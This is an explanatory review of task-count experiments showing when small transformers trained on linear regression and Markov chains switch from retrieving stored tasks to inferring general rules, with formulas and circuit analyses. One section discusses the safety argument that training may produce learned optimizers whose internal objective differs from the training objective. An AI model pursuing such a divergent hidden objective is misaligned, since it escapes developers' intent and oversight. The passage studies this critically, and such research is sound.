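# How the number of training tasks decides between memorizing and general rules in transformers trained on Markov chains, modular arithmetic and function classes

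## What a task-count experiment is and what it measures

A task-count experiment tests when a neural network switches from stored answers to a general rule. Researchers pick a family of related problems, called *tasks*, such as fitting linear functions to noisy points or predicting symbols in random sequences. They train the same kind of small network on that family many times, each time from scratch, and vary the number of distinct tasks in the training set, called the *task count*. After each run, they test the network on the training tasks and on *held-out tasks*, which come from the same family but were not in the training set. The network usually does well only on the training tasks when the task count is low, but often does about equally well on both sets when it is high.

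The networks are transformers, the architecture that large language models also use. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, symbols or numbers) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then alternate between two operations. In these networks, attention compares the vector at each position with the vectors at earlier positions and brings in information from those that match. A feed-forward layer then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network predicts the next token. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern these operations, to reduce the prediction error.

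Given a few pairs of inputs and outputs that follow some rule, a trained transformer can often apply the rule to a new input without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, describe it as learning that has moved from slow weight changes to a fast computation inside the network. Some authors use the term only for networks that can handle new tasks. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, also use it for networks that only recognise a task from training and apply what they have stored.

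### The common design

Linear regression is the simplest example, and research on task counts largely grew out of it. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined a task as a vector $w$ of eight numbers. A data point is another such vector, $x$, and its target is $y = w \cdot x$ plus random noise. Before training, they drew $M$ task vectors from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one of the $M$ vectors at random, drew fresh points and noise, and combined them into 16 point-target pairs. The transformer had to predict each target from the pairs before it, without being given $w$.

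They tested each network on the $M$ vectors it was trained on, with new points and new noise, and also on new vectors drawn from the same Gaussian. Then they raised $M$ and trained another network.

Because the points are fresh, the same sequence practically never comes up twice, so a network gains nothing by storing sequences. Only the $M$ vectors recur. In this literature, a network that "memorizes" is therefore one that has stored tasks, and it still has to use the input to identify the current task.

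Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, described this experiment in a general form: a distribution over all possible tasks, a finite sample of tasks from it, and a stream of fresh sequences built from the sampled tasks. They ran it on balls drawn from urns, linear regression and a classification problem, and found the same two kinds of behaviour in each.

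### Retrieval and inference

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, call these two kinds of behaviour retrieval and inference. In a *retrieval solution* the network works out which training task the input most resembles and applies what it has stored about that task. In an *inference solution* it estimates the rule from the input alone, and the particular tasks in the training set play no part. Park and colleagues worked with Markov chains (random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before), where both solutions have explicit formulas. They have explicit formulas in linear regression too. Retrieval estimates the task vector as a weighted average of the stored ones,

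$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A stored vector $w_i$ gets a large weight $p_i$ if it fits the pairs in the input well. Inference is ridge regression, a standard form of least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

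Here $X$ holds the points in the input, $y$ holds their targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Both formulas give Bayesian estimates and differ only in the prior, the assumption about which tasks can occur. The prior for the retrieval formula allows only the $M$ stored vectors, while the prior for the ridge formula allows any vector from the Gaussian.

The formulas show why researchers compare the two test scores. The ridge formula contains no $w_i$, so a network that follows it must do equally well, on average, on training tasks and held-out ones. The retrieval estimate is always a blend of stored vectors, so it will usually miss a new vector, however many examples the input holds. A network that follows it will therefore do worse on held-out tasks than on training tasks.

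A gap between scores on training tasks and held-out tasks is good evidence that the network uses something it stored about the training tasks. Equal scores are weaker evidence for inference. A network can be equally bad at both kinds of task, for instance early in training. And if the training set holds so many tasks that any new task's vector lies close to a stored one, retrieval will also do well on held-out tasks. Raventós and colleagues therefore also measured how far the network's individual predictions lay from those of each formula, which is possible only in task families simple enough for the formulas to exist.

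On the training tasks, retrieval is the best possible strategy, and, as Gibson and colleagues note for Markov chains, it needs less input to predict well. But it requires the network to store every task in its weights. Wurgaft and colleagues use this trade-off to explain why training can produce an inference solution at all. As the task count grows, retrieval takes more storage and its advantage in accuracy shrinks, so a training process biased towards simple solutions should at some point favour inference. With three fitted parameters for each set of 11 training runs, their model closely reproduced the networks' outputs (a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in linear regression, where 1 is a perfect fit). The weak point is how they estimated simplicity. They compressed the code and data for each solution with ordinary compression software, and in three of the classification conditions they had to multiply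 the code size of the general solution by five to get a good fit.

### Task count, examples per task, examples in the input

Three quantities are easy to confuse in these experiments. The task count is the number of distinct tasks in the training set. The number of examples per task is the amount of training data for each task. The number of examples in the input is how many the network can use to make one prediction.

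If the total amount of training stays fixed, adding tasks reduces the number of examples per task. Raventós and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences in total. With 32 tasks, each task gets about 4 million sequences, and with 32,768 tasks, about 3,900. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also fixes the total, at 1.2 million training prompts, so going from 24 tasks to 192 cuts the prompts per task from 50,000 to 6,250. A change in behaviour as the task count grows could therefore come from having more tasks or from having fewer examples of each. To separate the two, Raventós and colleagues also kept the task count $M$ fixed and doubled or quadrupled the number of sequences per step.

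In modular arithmetic (whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value), each task has a finite number of possible examples, so He and colleagues could hold out some examples as well as some tasks. They split the tasks and the examples separately, which gives four test scores, compared with two for regression.

The number of examples in the input limits what inference can achieve. Fewer than eight pairs cannot determine eight unknown numbers, even without noise. On training tasks, the two formulas differ most on these short inputs and give nearly the same results on long ones. On held-out tasks, they differ even on long inputs.

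Many papers call the task count "task diversity", but a thousand tasks may all be nearly alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of the tasks. Their task vectors were directions in ten-dimensional space, and they trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed axis. Without noise, and with new directions for every sequence, networks with training angles below about 120 degrees solved new tasks inside the training region and failed outside it. Above that angle, they solved tasks in every direction. Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the task count together and found three regimes: failure on all new tasks, success on new tasks inside the region only, and success everywhere. The usual held-out test does not distinguish the last two, because its new tasks come from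 the same distribution as the training tasks. Several papers still label these new tasks "out-of-distribution".

### The linear regression result

With up to about 64 training tasks, the main eight-layer network of Raventós and colleagues matched the retrieval formula, doing very well on training tasks and poorly on held-out ones. Above 64 tasks, its error on held-out tasks fell well below the formula's and approached that of ridge regression. The *task-count threshold* they report is much higher, between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), because they define it by the effect of more training data. From about a thousand tasks up to the threshold, training on more sequences per task moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression, while beyond the threshold it moved them closer. A smaller, four-layer network had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks.

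The evidence suggests that the training set at the threshold had not simply covered the space of tasks. At that point the retrieval formula still did much worse than ridge regression on held-out tasks, and the network did not. Raventós and colleagues also tried a blurred version of retrieval, which widened each stored vector into a small cloud with the width tuned for new tasks, and the network beat that too. When they raised the dimension of the problem from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only rose from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

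The exact figure means little outside its set-up. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, repeated the experiment with a two-layer network, again with eight dimensions and 16 pairs. Their fully trained networks matched retrieval up to 128 tasks and ridge regression from 362 upwards, and the runs at 182 and 256 fell in between. These numbers are far below 16,384, partly because the two studies defined the change differently. Carroll and colleagues went by which formula the finished network resembled. By that measure, the network of Raventós and colleagues was already moving away from retrieval at 64 tasks, but it still did not match ridge regression at 1,024.

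Researchers disagree about whether the threshold would survive unlimited training. At intermediate task counts, good performance on held-out tasks can appear and later fade (transience), and Carroll and colleagues leave open why this stops at higher counts. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network for four times as long and found the threshold in the same place. Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute the idea that a network above the threshold only ever gets closer to the general solution. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the predictions approached both ridge regression and retrieval as training went on, but approached retrieval faster. This is a fair objection to measuring only one distance, but the distance to ridge regression was still shrinking when their training ended, and the eventual return to retrieval is their extrapolation. In Markov chain experiments,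 *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that the transition moved to higher task counts when training increased from 30,000 steps to 100,000. Gibson and colleagues find evidence for two thresholds, with a lasting general solution only above the upper one. A task-count threshold is therefore best reported with the length of training.

### The argument about learned optimization

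Safety researchers have a reason of their own to care about the switch. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training will produce a network that is itself an optimizer. By this they mean a network that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Their worry is that this objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on. They argued that varied training environments favour such networks, and illustrated the point with a toy model. Suppose there are $N$ environments, each of which needs its own policy, and that training has a total effort $P$ to spend. Producing a network that can do an amount $x$ of searching for itself costs $f(x)$. Training must spread the rest over all $N$ environments, so the effort that goes into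 any one of them is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks while $x$ stays the same, because the network can use all of its search on the environment it is in. With enough different environments, a general procedure therefore works better than stored answers.

The task count is a fair stand-in for $N$, and task-count experiments can test whether more tasks shift training from stored answers to a procedure that works on new tasks. In linear regression, they do. Test scores can't show whether that procedure is an optimizer, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure and explicitly not by its behaviour. Ridge regression has a closed formula, so it can be computed without any search. Other researchers have worked out weights that would make a transformer run gradient descent (step-by-step error reduction) on the examples in its input.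 That would come closer to the definition, but Raventós and colleagues cautioned that it would take more experiments to show that trained networks match those constructions.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the worry that a network's internal objective could differ from its training objective. The networks only predict targets, and the held-out tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so such a mismatch would be unlikely to show. The toy model assumes that every environment needs a completely different policy, whereas tasks in a regression family share nearly all their structure. That shared structure probably makes a general procedure much easier to find than it would be in the environments Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

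## Learning from an unlimited supply of Markov chains, in stages

If every training sequence comes from a new task, a network has no recurring tasks to memorize and can only improve by learning a rule that works from the input alone. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers this way on Markov chains and tracked how the rule developed. This is the limiting case of increasing the number of tasks. With a finite training set, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found that networks memorize the training chains unless both the set and the network are large enough. Even with nothing to memorize, Edelman and colleagues' networks spent most of their training on a simpler, worse rule before they learned the best one.

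### Markov chains and the prior over them

A Markov chain produces symbols one at a time, and the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. The *transition matrix* $P$ lists these probabilities, with $P_{ij}$ the probability that symbol $j$ follows symbol $i$. Each row sums to 1. Suppose that A leads to B with probability 0.9, and B leads to A with probability 0.6:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

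Over a long sequence, the share of each symbol settles at a fixed value. These shares form the *stationary distribution* $\pi$, which satisfies $\pi P = \pi$. Here it is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The stationary distribution omits much of the information in the matrix. For example, B makes up 60% of all symbols but 90% of those that come right after an A.

Edelman and colleagues drew each row of the matrix independently from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. They mainly used the flat version, where every such list is equally likely. With two symbols, this means picking the probability of moving from A to B uniformly between 0 and 1, and likewise for B to A. They drew the first symbol of each sequence from the chain's stationary distribution.

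### Unigram and bigram prediction

A *unigram* prediction uses only how often each symbol has occurred in the input. A *bigram* prediction uses how often each symbol has followed the current one. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times that $j$ has followed $i$ in the input, $N_i$ the total number of moves from $i$, and $k$ the number of symbols. Under the flat prior, the best bigram estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

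In the sequence A B A B A B B A, A and B each appear four times, so the unigram prediction gives B a probability of 1/2. The current symbol is A, and B followed each of the three earlier As, so the bigram prediction gives B a probability of $(1+3)/(2+3) = 4/5$.

The added ones come from the prior. Before the sequence starts, every value of $p$, the probability of moving from A to B, is equally likely. After three such moves, the density of $p$ is proportional to $p^3$, and its mean is

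$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^3\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3\,dp} = \frac{1/5}{1/4} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

Without the prior, three observations would be enough to make B certain. (The formula ignores the small amount of information that the first symbol carries about the matrix, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.)

This estimate is the inference solution for the family. Retrieval approaches the same formula as the number of stored chains grows without bound, because its weighted average over them becomes an average over the whole prior. The ones added to the counts come from that same average.

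### The three stages

The networks had two layers, each with one attention head (a single attention operation), and no feed-forward layers. Most runs used chains with two or three distinct symbols and sequences 100 symbols long. Each training step used 64 sequences, each from a newly drawn chain. A run took less than ten minutes on a small graphics card.

To find out which rule a network was following, Edelman and colleagues compared its predictions with uniform, unigram and bigram predictions throughout training. They measured the distance with the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

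$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

It is zero if the two are identical. For the sequence above, the divergence of the unigram prediction from the bigram one is about 0.19.

The network's predictions were uniform at first. The error soon fell, and the predictions came close to the unigram rule, where they stayed for a long time with only slight improvement. Then the error dropped abruptly again as the predictions moved away from the unigram rule and toward the bigram rule, and the network ended up close to the best possible error. In the three-symbol runs, this second drop came after roughly 92,000 of about 125,000 sequences. Ten runs with different random seeds all went through the same stages, although the length of the plateau varied.

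With eight symbols, the unigram stage became visible only when the sequences were 200 symbols long. The more symbols a random chain has, the closer its stationary distribution tends to be to uniform, so unigram prediction improves less on guessing. A plateau before the final drop also appeared at the shorter length.

Unigram prediction is also a general solution, so comparing scores on training and held-out tasks would not distinguish it from bigram prediction. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the model's predictions with explicit formulas.

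### How two layers build a statistical induction head

Researchers had already found *induction heads* in large language models. These are circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Edelman and colleagues showed that a two-layer attention network can use a similar circuit, which they call a *statistical induction head*, to average over the symbols that followed each earlier occurrence of the current symbol.

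In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and copies that symbol into its own vector. Every vector then holds two symbols, its own and the previous one. In the second layer, the last position attends to all positions whose *previous* symbol matches the current symbol. It spreads its attention evenly over them and averages the symbols they hold. For the example sequence, the circuit works as follows:

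| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | A | B | A | B | A | B | B | A |
| Previous symbol, copied by layer 1 | – | A | B | A | B | A | B | B |
| Attention from position 8 in layer 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

All three selected positions hold B, so the average is entirely B. The networks' attention matched this construction by the end of training, but not during the unigram stage. This match is better evidence for the bigram rule than the predictions alone, because it shows the intermediate steps of the computation.

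A one-layer network never improved noticeably on the unigram rule, even after about a million sequences, eight times the usual run. Adding feed-forward layers or changing how the network encoded positions made no difference. The construction suggests that one layer fails because the attention a position receives can depend on its own symbol and its distance from the end, but not on the symbol before it, which no earlier layer has copied in. The network therefore can't distinguish a B that came after an A from a B that came after another B. In theory a one-layer network can solve the task, but *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) notes that it would have to be exponentially large.

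### Whether the unigram solution gets in the way

Edelman and colleagues changed the chains in the training data to test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders the model in learning the bigram rule.

They first trained networks only on *doubly stochastic* matrices, whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Such a chain has a uniform stationary distribution, so counting single symbols is no better than guessing. The order of the symbols can still be highly predictable, for example when A and B each lead to the other 90% of the time. Networks trained on these chains skipped the unigram plateau and formed an induction head much sooner. They also did well on the original, wider range of chains.

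Edelman and colleagues then trained networks on a mixture of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% chains in which all rows are identical. In a chain with identical rows, the next symbol doesn't depend on the current one, so unigram prediction is the best possible in the long run. These networks received as many doubly stochastic sequences as the networks trained only on doubly stochastic chains, plus the sequences with identical rows. Despite the extra data, they took longer to form the induction head, though they reached a slightly lower final error. Edelman and colleagues report averages over ten seeds with 95% confidence intervals.

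The mixture experiment is the more convincing of the two, because restricting training to doubly stochastic chains changes more than how useful unigram prediction is. The extra sequences in the mixture clearly slowed learning, but it is less certain that they did so because the network had settled on a unigram solution. They also changed the weight updates at every step, and an experiment that changes only the data can't separate these effects. Edelman and colleagues say only that the unigram solution may cause the delay.

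### What the minimal model proves

To study the order in which the two layers learn, Edelman and colleagues reduced the network to two sets of weights. A vector $v$ replaces the first layer and controls how far back each position reads. A matrix $W$ replaces the second layer and controls how strongly each symbol matches the current one. For a sequence whose last symbol is $x_T$, the score of $s$ as the next symbol is

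$$f_s = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[x_i = s] \sum_{j=0}^{i} a_{ij}\, W_{x_T,\,x_{i-j}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{i} e^{v_\ell}}.$$

The outer sum runs over all positions that hold $s$. The weights $a_{ij}$ set how much the symbol at position $i-j$ matters. If $v$ puts all the weight on $j=1$ and $W$ is the identity matrix, the score is the bigram count, the number of times $s$ has followed the current symbol. If $v$ is zero and all entries of $W$ are equal, the score is proportional to the number of times $s$ has occurred.

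Suppose $v$ and $W$ both start at zero. While all entries of $W$ are equal, the model's output doesn't depend on which earlier symbol it reads, so the gradient for $v$ is zero and the first step changes only $W$. Edelman and colleagues proved that this step turns $W$ into a mixture of the identity matrix and a constant matrix, up to an error that is small for long sequences. Once the diagonal of $W$ is larger than the rest, the output depends on how far back the model reads. The second step then raises $v_1$, the weight for one place back, above the other weights in $v$. After these two steps, the scores are a weighted sum of bigram and unigram counts. With two symbols and the flat prior, the bigram part has the larger weight.

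The second layer has to learn its part before the first layer receives any useful signal. This order and the much larger step size that the first layer needs both fit the sudden change after a long plateau. But the proof covers only two steps of gradient descent on the average loss, with step sizes chosen for the purpose. It applies to two symbols with the flat prior, or to mixtures of doubly stochastic chains and chains with identical rows. It doesn't show that longer training ends at the bigram rule, or that the unigram solution causes the delay.

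The plateau also seems to depend on details of the model. The minimal model in the paper's first version had no softmax (the exponential weighting in $a_{ij}$) and spent little or no time at the unigram solution, although it could represent that solution. The minimal model in the final version went through both stages.

One prediction from the simplified analysis did hold in full transformers. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer gave extra weight to symbols an odd number of places back, although only the symbol one place back is useful in the end. This is probably because odd distances are partly informative. The symbols one and three places back both tend to differ from the current one in a chain that mostly alternates between two symbols, and to match it in a chain that mostly repeats itself. The symbol two places back tends to match the current one in both kinds of chain, so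 it doesn't help to tell them apart.

### Chains with longer memory

In a Markov chain of *order* $k$, the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. Edelman and colleagues trained networks with three heads per layer on chains of order 2, using sequences of 200 symbols. Learning now had a fourth stage, after the bigram stage, in which the networks used trigrams, predicting from the last two symbols. One first-layer head specialized in copying the symbol one place back, and another in copying the symbol two places back. Networks with one head per layer did not get past bigram prediction, which suggested that a two-layer network needs one first-layer head for each past symbol the prediction depends on.

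That turned out to be a matter of training time. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained single-head networks for longer and found that two layers were enough for chains of order 4, and three layers for order 8, the highest order they tried. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper.

Rajaraman and colleagues also worked out how a single head per layer can collect several symbols. The first layer combines each symbol with the one before it, so every vector covers two symbols. The next layer combines that vector with the one two places back, for a total of four. Each layer doubles the reach, so an attention-only network can handle order $k$ with $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. They proved that three layers are enough for any order if the network also has layer normalization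 (a rescaling of each vector) and feed-forward layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* later reduced this to two layers with a single head.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but much less has been proved about whether training finds them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds the induction head, but only for chains of order 1 in a simplified network. For higher orders, the evidence comes from experiments.

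### What an induction head computes

The circuit in the table predicts B with certainty, while the best prediction gives B a probability of 4/5. Edelman and colleagues pointed out that rescaling the output can bring the error close to the optimum. A trained network might also smooth its counts inside the circuit, and D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) identified two ways it does this in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*.

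One uses a special token at the beginning of the sequence. The second layer can give this token a fixed amount of attention whatever the input contains, and the token contributes equally to every symbol. In the example, suppose each of the three matching positions gets an attention weight of 1 and the start token gets 2. The start token then adds 1 to A and 1 to B, which are the added ones in the formula, and the prediction for B is $(3+1)/(3+2) = 4/5$.

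The other way is to match less strictly. Ordinary attention gives some weight to positions that don't match, which in the example are three As and one B. If each matching position gets $w$ times the weight of a non-matching one, the prediction for B is $(3w+1)/(3w+4)$, which equals 4/5 when $w$ is about 3.7. With longer memory, positions can also match in part. The circuit multiplies a position's weight by a fixed factor for each symbol that matches, so partial matches still affect the prediction when exact ones are rare. Designers of older language models used a similar remedy for word sequences that appeared too rarely to give reliable counts.

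D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on chains of order 2 with five symbols. When the rows of the transition matrix were independent, networks with a start token came close to the best possible predictions by adding a constant to the counts, while networks without one relied on partial matches. In another experiment, pairs ending in the same symbol had related next-symbol probabilities, so partial matches were informative. The trained networks then used partial matches even when they had a start token, and they predicted better than every tested rule that added the same constant to all counts. They also gave more weight to matches on the most recent symbol, which were more informative. A hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained networks. Together with the attention patterns, this is strong evidence that the circuit accounts for most of what these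 small networks do.

### Chains with variable memory

In a *variable-order* Markov chain, the number of previous symbols needed to predict the next one depends on what those symbols are. In a chain on a, b and c, for example, the last symbol might be enough if it is b or c, but if it is a, the symbol before it matters too. The network has to learn how many previous symbols to use in each case, as well as the probabilities.

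Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains*, compared transformers with context-tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm that is optimal for this task under a matching prior. For each possible ending $s$ of the sequence so far, the algorithm calculates $P_e(s)$, the probability that smoothed counts assign to everything that has followed $s$. It then combines shorter and longer endings:

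$$P_w(s) = \lambda P_e(s) + (1-\lambda)\prod_q P_w(qs).$$

Here $qs$ is the ending $s$ with one more symbol $q$ in front, and $\lambda$ is the prior probability that $s$ is already long enough. At the maximum length, $P_w$ equals $P_e$. The next-symbol prediction follows from $P_w$ for the empty ending.

Zhou and colleagues drew a new chain for each sequence, using three symbols, a maximum order of 5 and sequences of 1,536 symbols. One-layer networks again did little better than unigram prediction. Networks with two or more layers followed the optimal algorithm fairly closely, and the gains from adding layers levelled off at about four.

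Networks with attention alone did considerably worse, although attention was sufficient in the fixed-order experiments. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that attention gathers the counts for endings of different lengths, and the feed-forward layers determine how those counts are combined. They constructed a transformer that reproduces the algorithm exactly with two more layers than the maximum order, which would be seven here. Two-layer networks still came close, probably because a feed-forward layer can learn a good approximation of the right combination from the raw counts. Results from a simplified network that was given the counts as input supported this explanation.

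### What the network still learns about the family

When every sequence comes from a new chain, a network can store only what the chains have in common. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) measured this by comparing networks with the best predictor for each family of chains, which is given the family and the prior but not the chain that generated the current sequence.

In one family, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair, whose first part had two possible values and whose second had eight. Each part followed its own Markov chain. A network that discovers the pairs has to estimate two small transition matrices with 58 free numbers in total, instead of one large matrix with 240. But the table that assigned symbols to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the best predictor lost 0.038 bits per symbol compared with knowing the chain exactly. Two-layer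 networks lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits lost by a predictor that ignores the pairs and counts ordinary bigrams. Eight-layer networks with four times as much training data lost 0.040. So the smaller networks ended up near a simpler general rule, much as Edelman's networks did during the unigram stage. The larger networks had both more layers and more data, so these figures alone don't show which made the difference.

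In another family, the table was the same in every sequence, and the networks learned to rely on it. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 symbols of a test chain, so that the learned pairs no longer followed separate chains. In one setting, they calculated that the loss of the best predictor for the original family would stay at about 2.24 bits per symbol, however long the sequence became. The trained network's loss was 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. A bigram count would keep improving on the same sequence, because it doesn't depend on the pairs.

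## A fixed set of Markov chains and four ways to predict them

Edelman and colleagues drew a new chain for every training sequence, so their networks had no chains to memorize. Park and colleagues used the same family of chains but fixed the set before training, so memorizing was possible. Their networks followed one of four strategies, or a blend of them, depending on the number of chains and the length of training. With an intermediate number of chains, a network could learn a general strategy early and then slowly shift to memorizing.

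### The set-up

Park and colleagues varied the number of tasks, $N$, over every power of two from 4 to 2,048. Each chain had ten symbols, and they drew each row of its transition matrix from the flat Dirichlet distribution. For every training sequence, they picked one of the $N$ chains at random and generated 512 new symbols from it. They also randomly set the probability of picking each chain, so some chains came up more often than others, but they report that this made no interesting difference.

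The network was a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and 64-dimensional vectors. It trained for about 108,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, or 13.8 million sequences. That averages about 216,000 sequences per chain when there are 64 chains and about 6,700 when there are 2,048.

To test a network, they gave it 400 symbols from a chain and recorded its prediction for each possible last symbol. Together these predictions form an estimated transition matrix $\hat{P}$, which they compared with the true matrix $P$:

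$$\sum_i \pi_i \sum_j \hat{P}_{ij}\log\frac{\hat{P}_{ij}}{P_{ij}}.$$

This is the KL divergence between each predicted row and the true row, averaged over rows and weighted by how often the chain visits each row's symbol. Below, "error" means this quantity.

### The four strategies

A network has four possible strategies, because it can either use the stored chains or ignore them, and it can count either single symbols or transitions between consecutive symbols.

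Let $P^{(n)}$ be the transition matrix of the $n$th stored chain, $\pi^{(n)}$ its stationary distribution and $p_n$ the probability of that chain in training. If the last symbol of the input is $i$, both retrieval strategies give the next symbol $j$ the probability

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, P^{(n)}_{ij}.$$

They differ in the weights $w_n$, which measure how well each stored chain fits the input $x_1, \dots, x_t$:

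$$\text{unigram retrieval: } w_n \propto p_n \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi^{(n)}_{x_s}, \qquad \text{bigram retrieval: } w_n \propto p_n \prod_{s=2}^{t} P^{(n)}_{x_{s-1}x_s}.$$

The inference strategies use only the counts in the input. Unigram inference gives $j$ its share of the symbols so far, with $m_j$ the number of times it has occurred, and bigram inference is the smoothed estimate that Edelman and colleagues' networks approached:

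$$\text{unigram inference: } \frac{m_j}{t}, \qquad \text{bigram inference: } \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

Unigram retrieval identifies the chain by counting symbols, but then predicts from that chain's full transition matrix, so its prediction still depends on the current symbol.

Suppose a training set contains two equally common chains on the symbols A and B. One chain switches symbols with probability 0.9 at each step, and the other with probability 0.5. The input is again A B A B A B B A.

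Both chains visit A and B equally often, so symbol counts don't distinguish them. Unigram retrieval therefore gives each chain a weight of 1/2 and predicts B with probability $(0.9+0.5)/2 = 0.70$. Bigram retrieval uses the seven moves in the input, six of which are switches. These seven moves have probability $0.9^6 \times 0.1 \approx 0.053$ under the 0.9 chain and $0.5^7 \approx 0.0078$ under the 0.5 chain, so the 0.9 chain gets a weight of 0.87. Bigram retrieval then predicts B with probability $0.87 \times 0.9 + 0.13 \times 0.5 \approx 0.85$.

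The table also gives each strategy's prediction after a very long input from a new chain that switches with probability 0.2.

| Strategy | Probability of B after A B A B A B B A | Probability of a switch after a long input from the new chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Unigram inference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | 0.80 | 0.20 |

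Chains drawn at random usually have different stationary distributions, so unigram retrieval can normally distinguish them, but more slowly than bigram retrieval. For a version of the experiment with 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues calculated that bigram retrieval nears its best performance after about 100 symbols, and unigram retrieval after about 1,000.

### Why retrieval fails on a new chain

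Only bigram inference predicts the new chain in the table correctly. Unigram retrieval stays at 0.70 because the new chain visits A and B equally often, like the stored chains, so the counts never make one stored chain more likely than the other.

Bigram retrieval does react to the moves, but it can only choose between 0.9 and 0.5 or blend them. After 20 moves with four switches, the likelihood of the 0.9 chain is $0.9^4 \times 0.1^{16}$, which is more than ten billion times smaller than the $0.5^{20}$ of the other chain. The prediction is by then 0.50, and it stays there however long the input becomes. The remaining error is

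$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.22.$$

More input removes any doubt about which stored chain fits best, but it doesn't bring that chain any closer to the true one.

With ten symbols, more input can even make retrieval worse on new chains. When the input is short, retrieval averages over many stored chains, and the average of many random rows is close to uniform. For rows drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution, a uniform prediction has an average error of 0.53. When the input is long, retrieval uses a single stored chain. A row from an unrelated chain has an average error of 0.90. The best-fitting chain does better than that, but Park and colleagues found in simulations that, with many symbols, the average of all chains was closer to a new chain than even the nearest stored chain was.

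At one point in training, a network trained on 16 chains made errors on held-out chains that first rose and then fell as the input got longer. Park and colleagues attribute this to the network relying on bigram retrieval for short inputs and shifting to unigram inference for long ones.

### The drop near 64 chains

At step 839, the error on held-out chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, then dropped abruptly. Above 64 chains, the networks predicted held-out chains almost as well as training chains. The error on training chains rose only slightly over the same range.

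Park and colleagues chose step 839, less than 1% of the way through training, because it shows the drop clearly. They also plotted the best held-out score that each network reached at any point in training, and again found the change at 64 chains. Therefore, 64 is the number of chains at which a network can reach a general strategy, but it needs more chains to keep using it. By the end of training, the network with 64 chains had returned to bigram retrieval, and Park and colleagues saw good held-out performance fade at task counts from roughly 32 to 1,024. With 2,048 chains, they saw no noticeable return to retrieval. If they had tested only the finished networks, they would have put the threshold well above 64.

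### Testing which strategy a network follows

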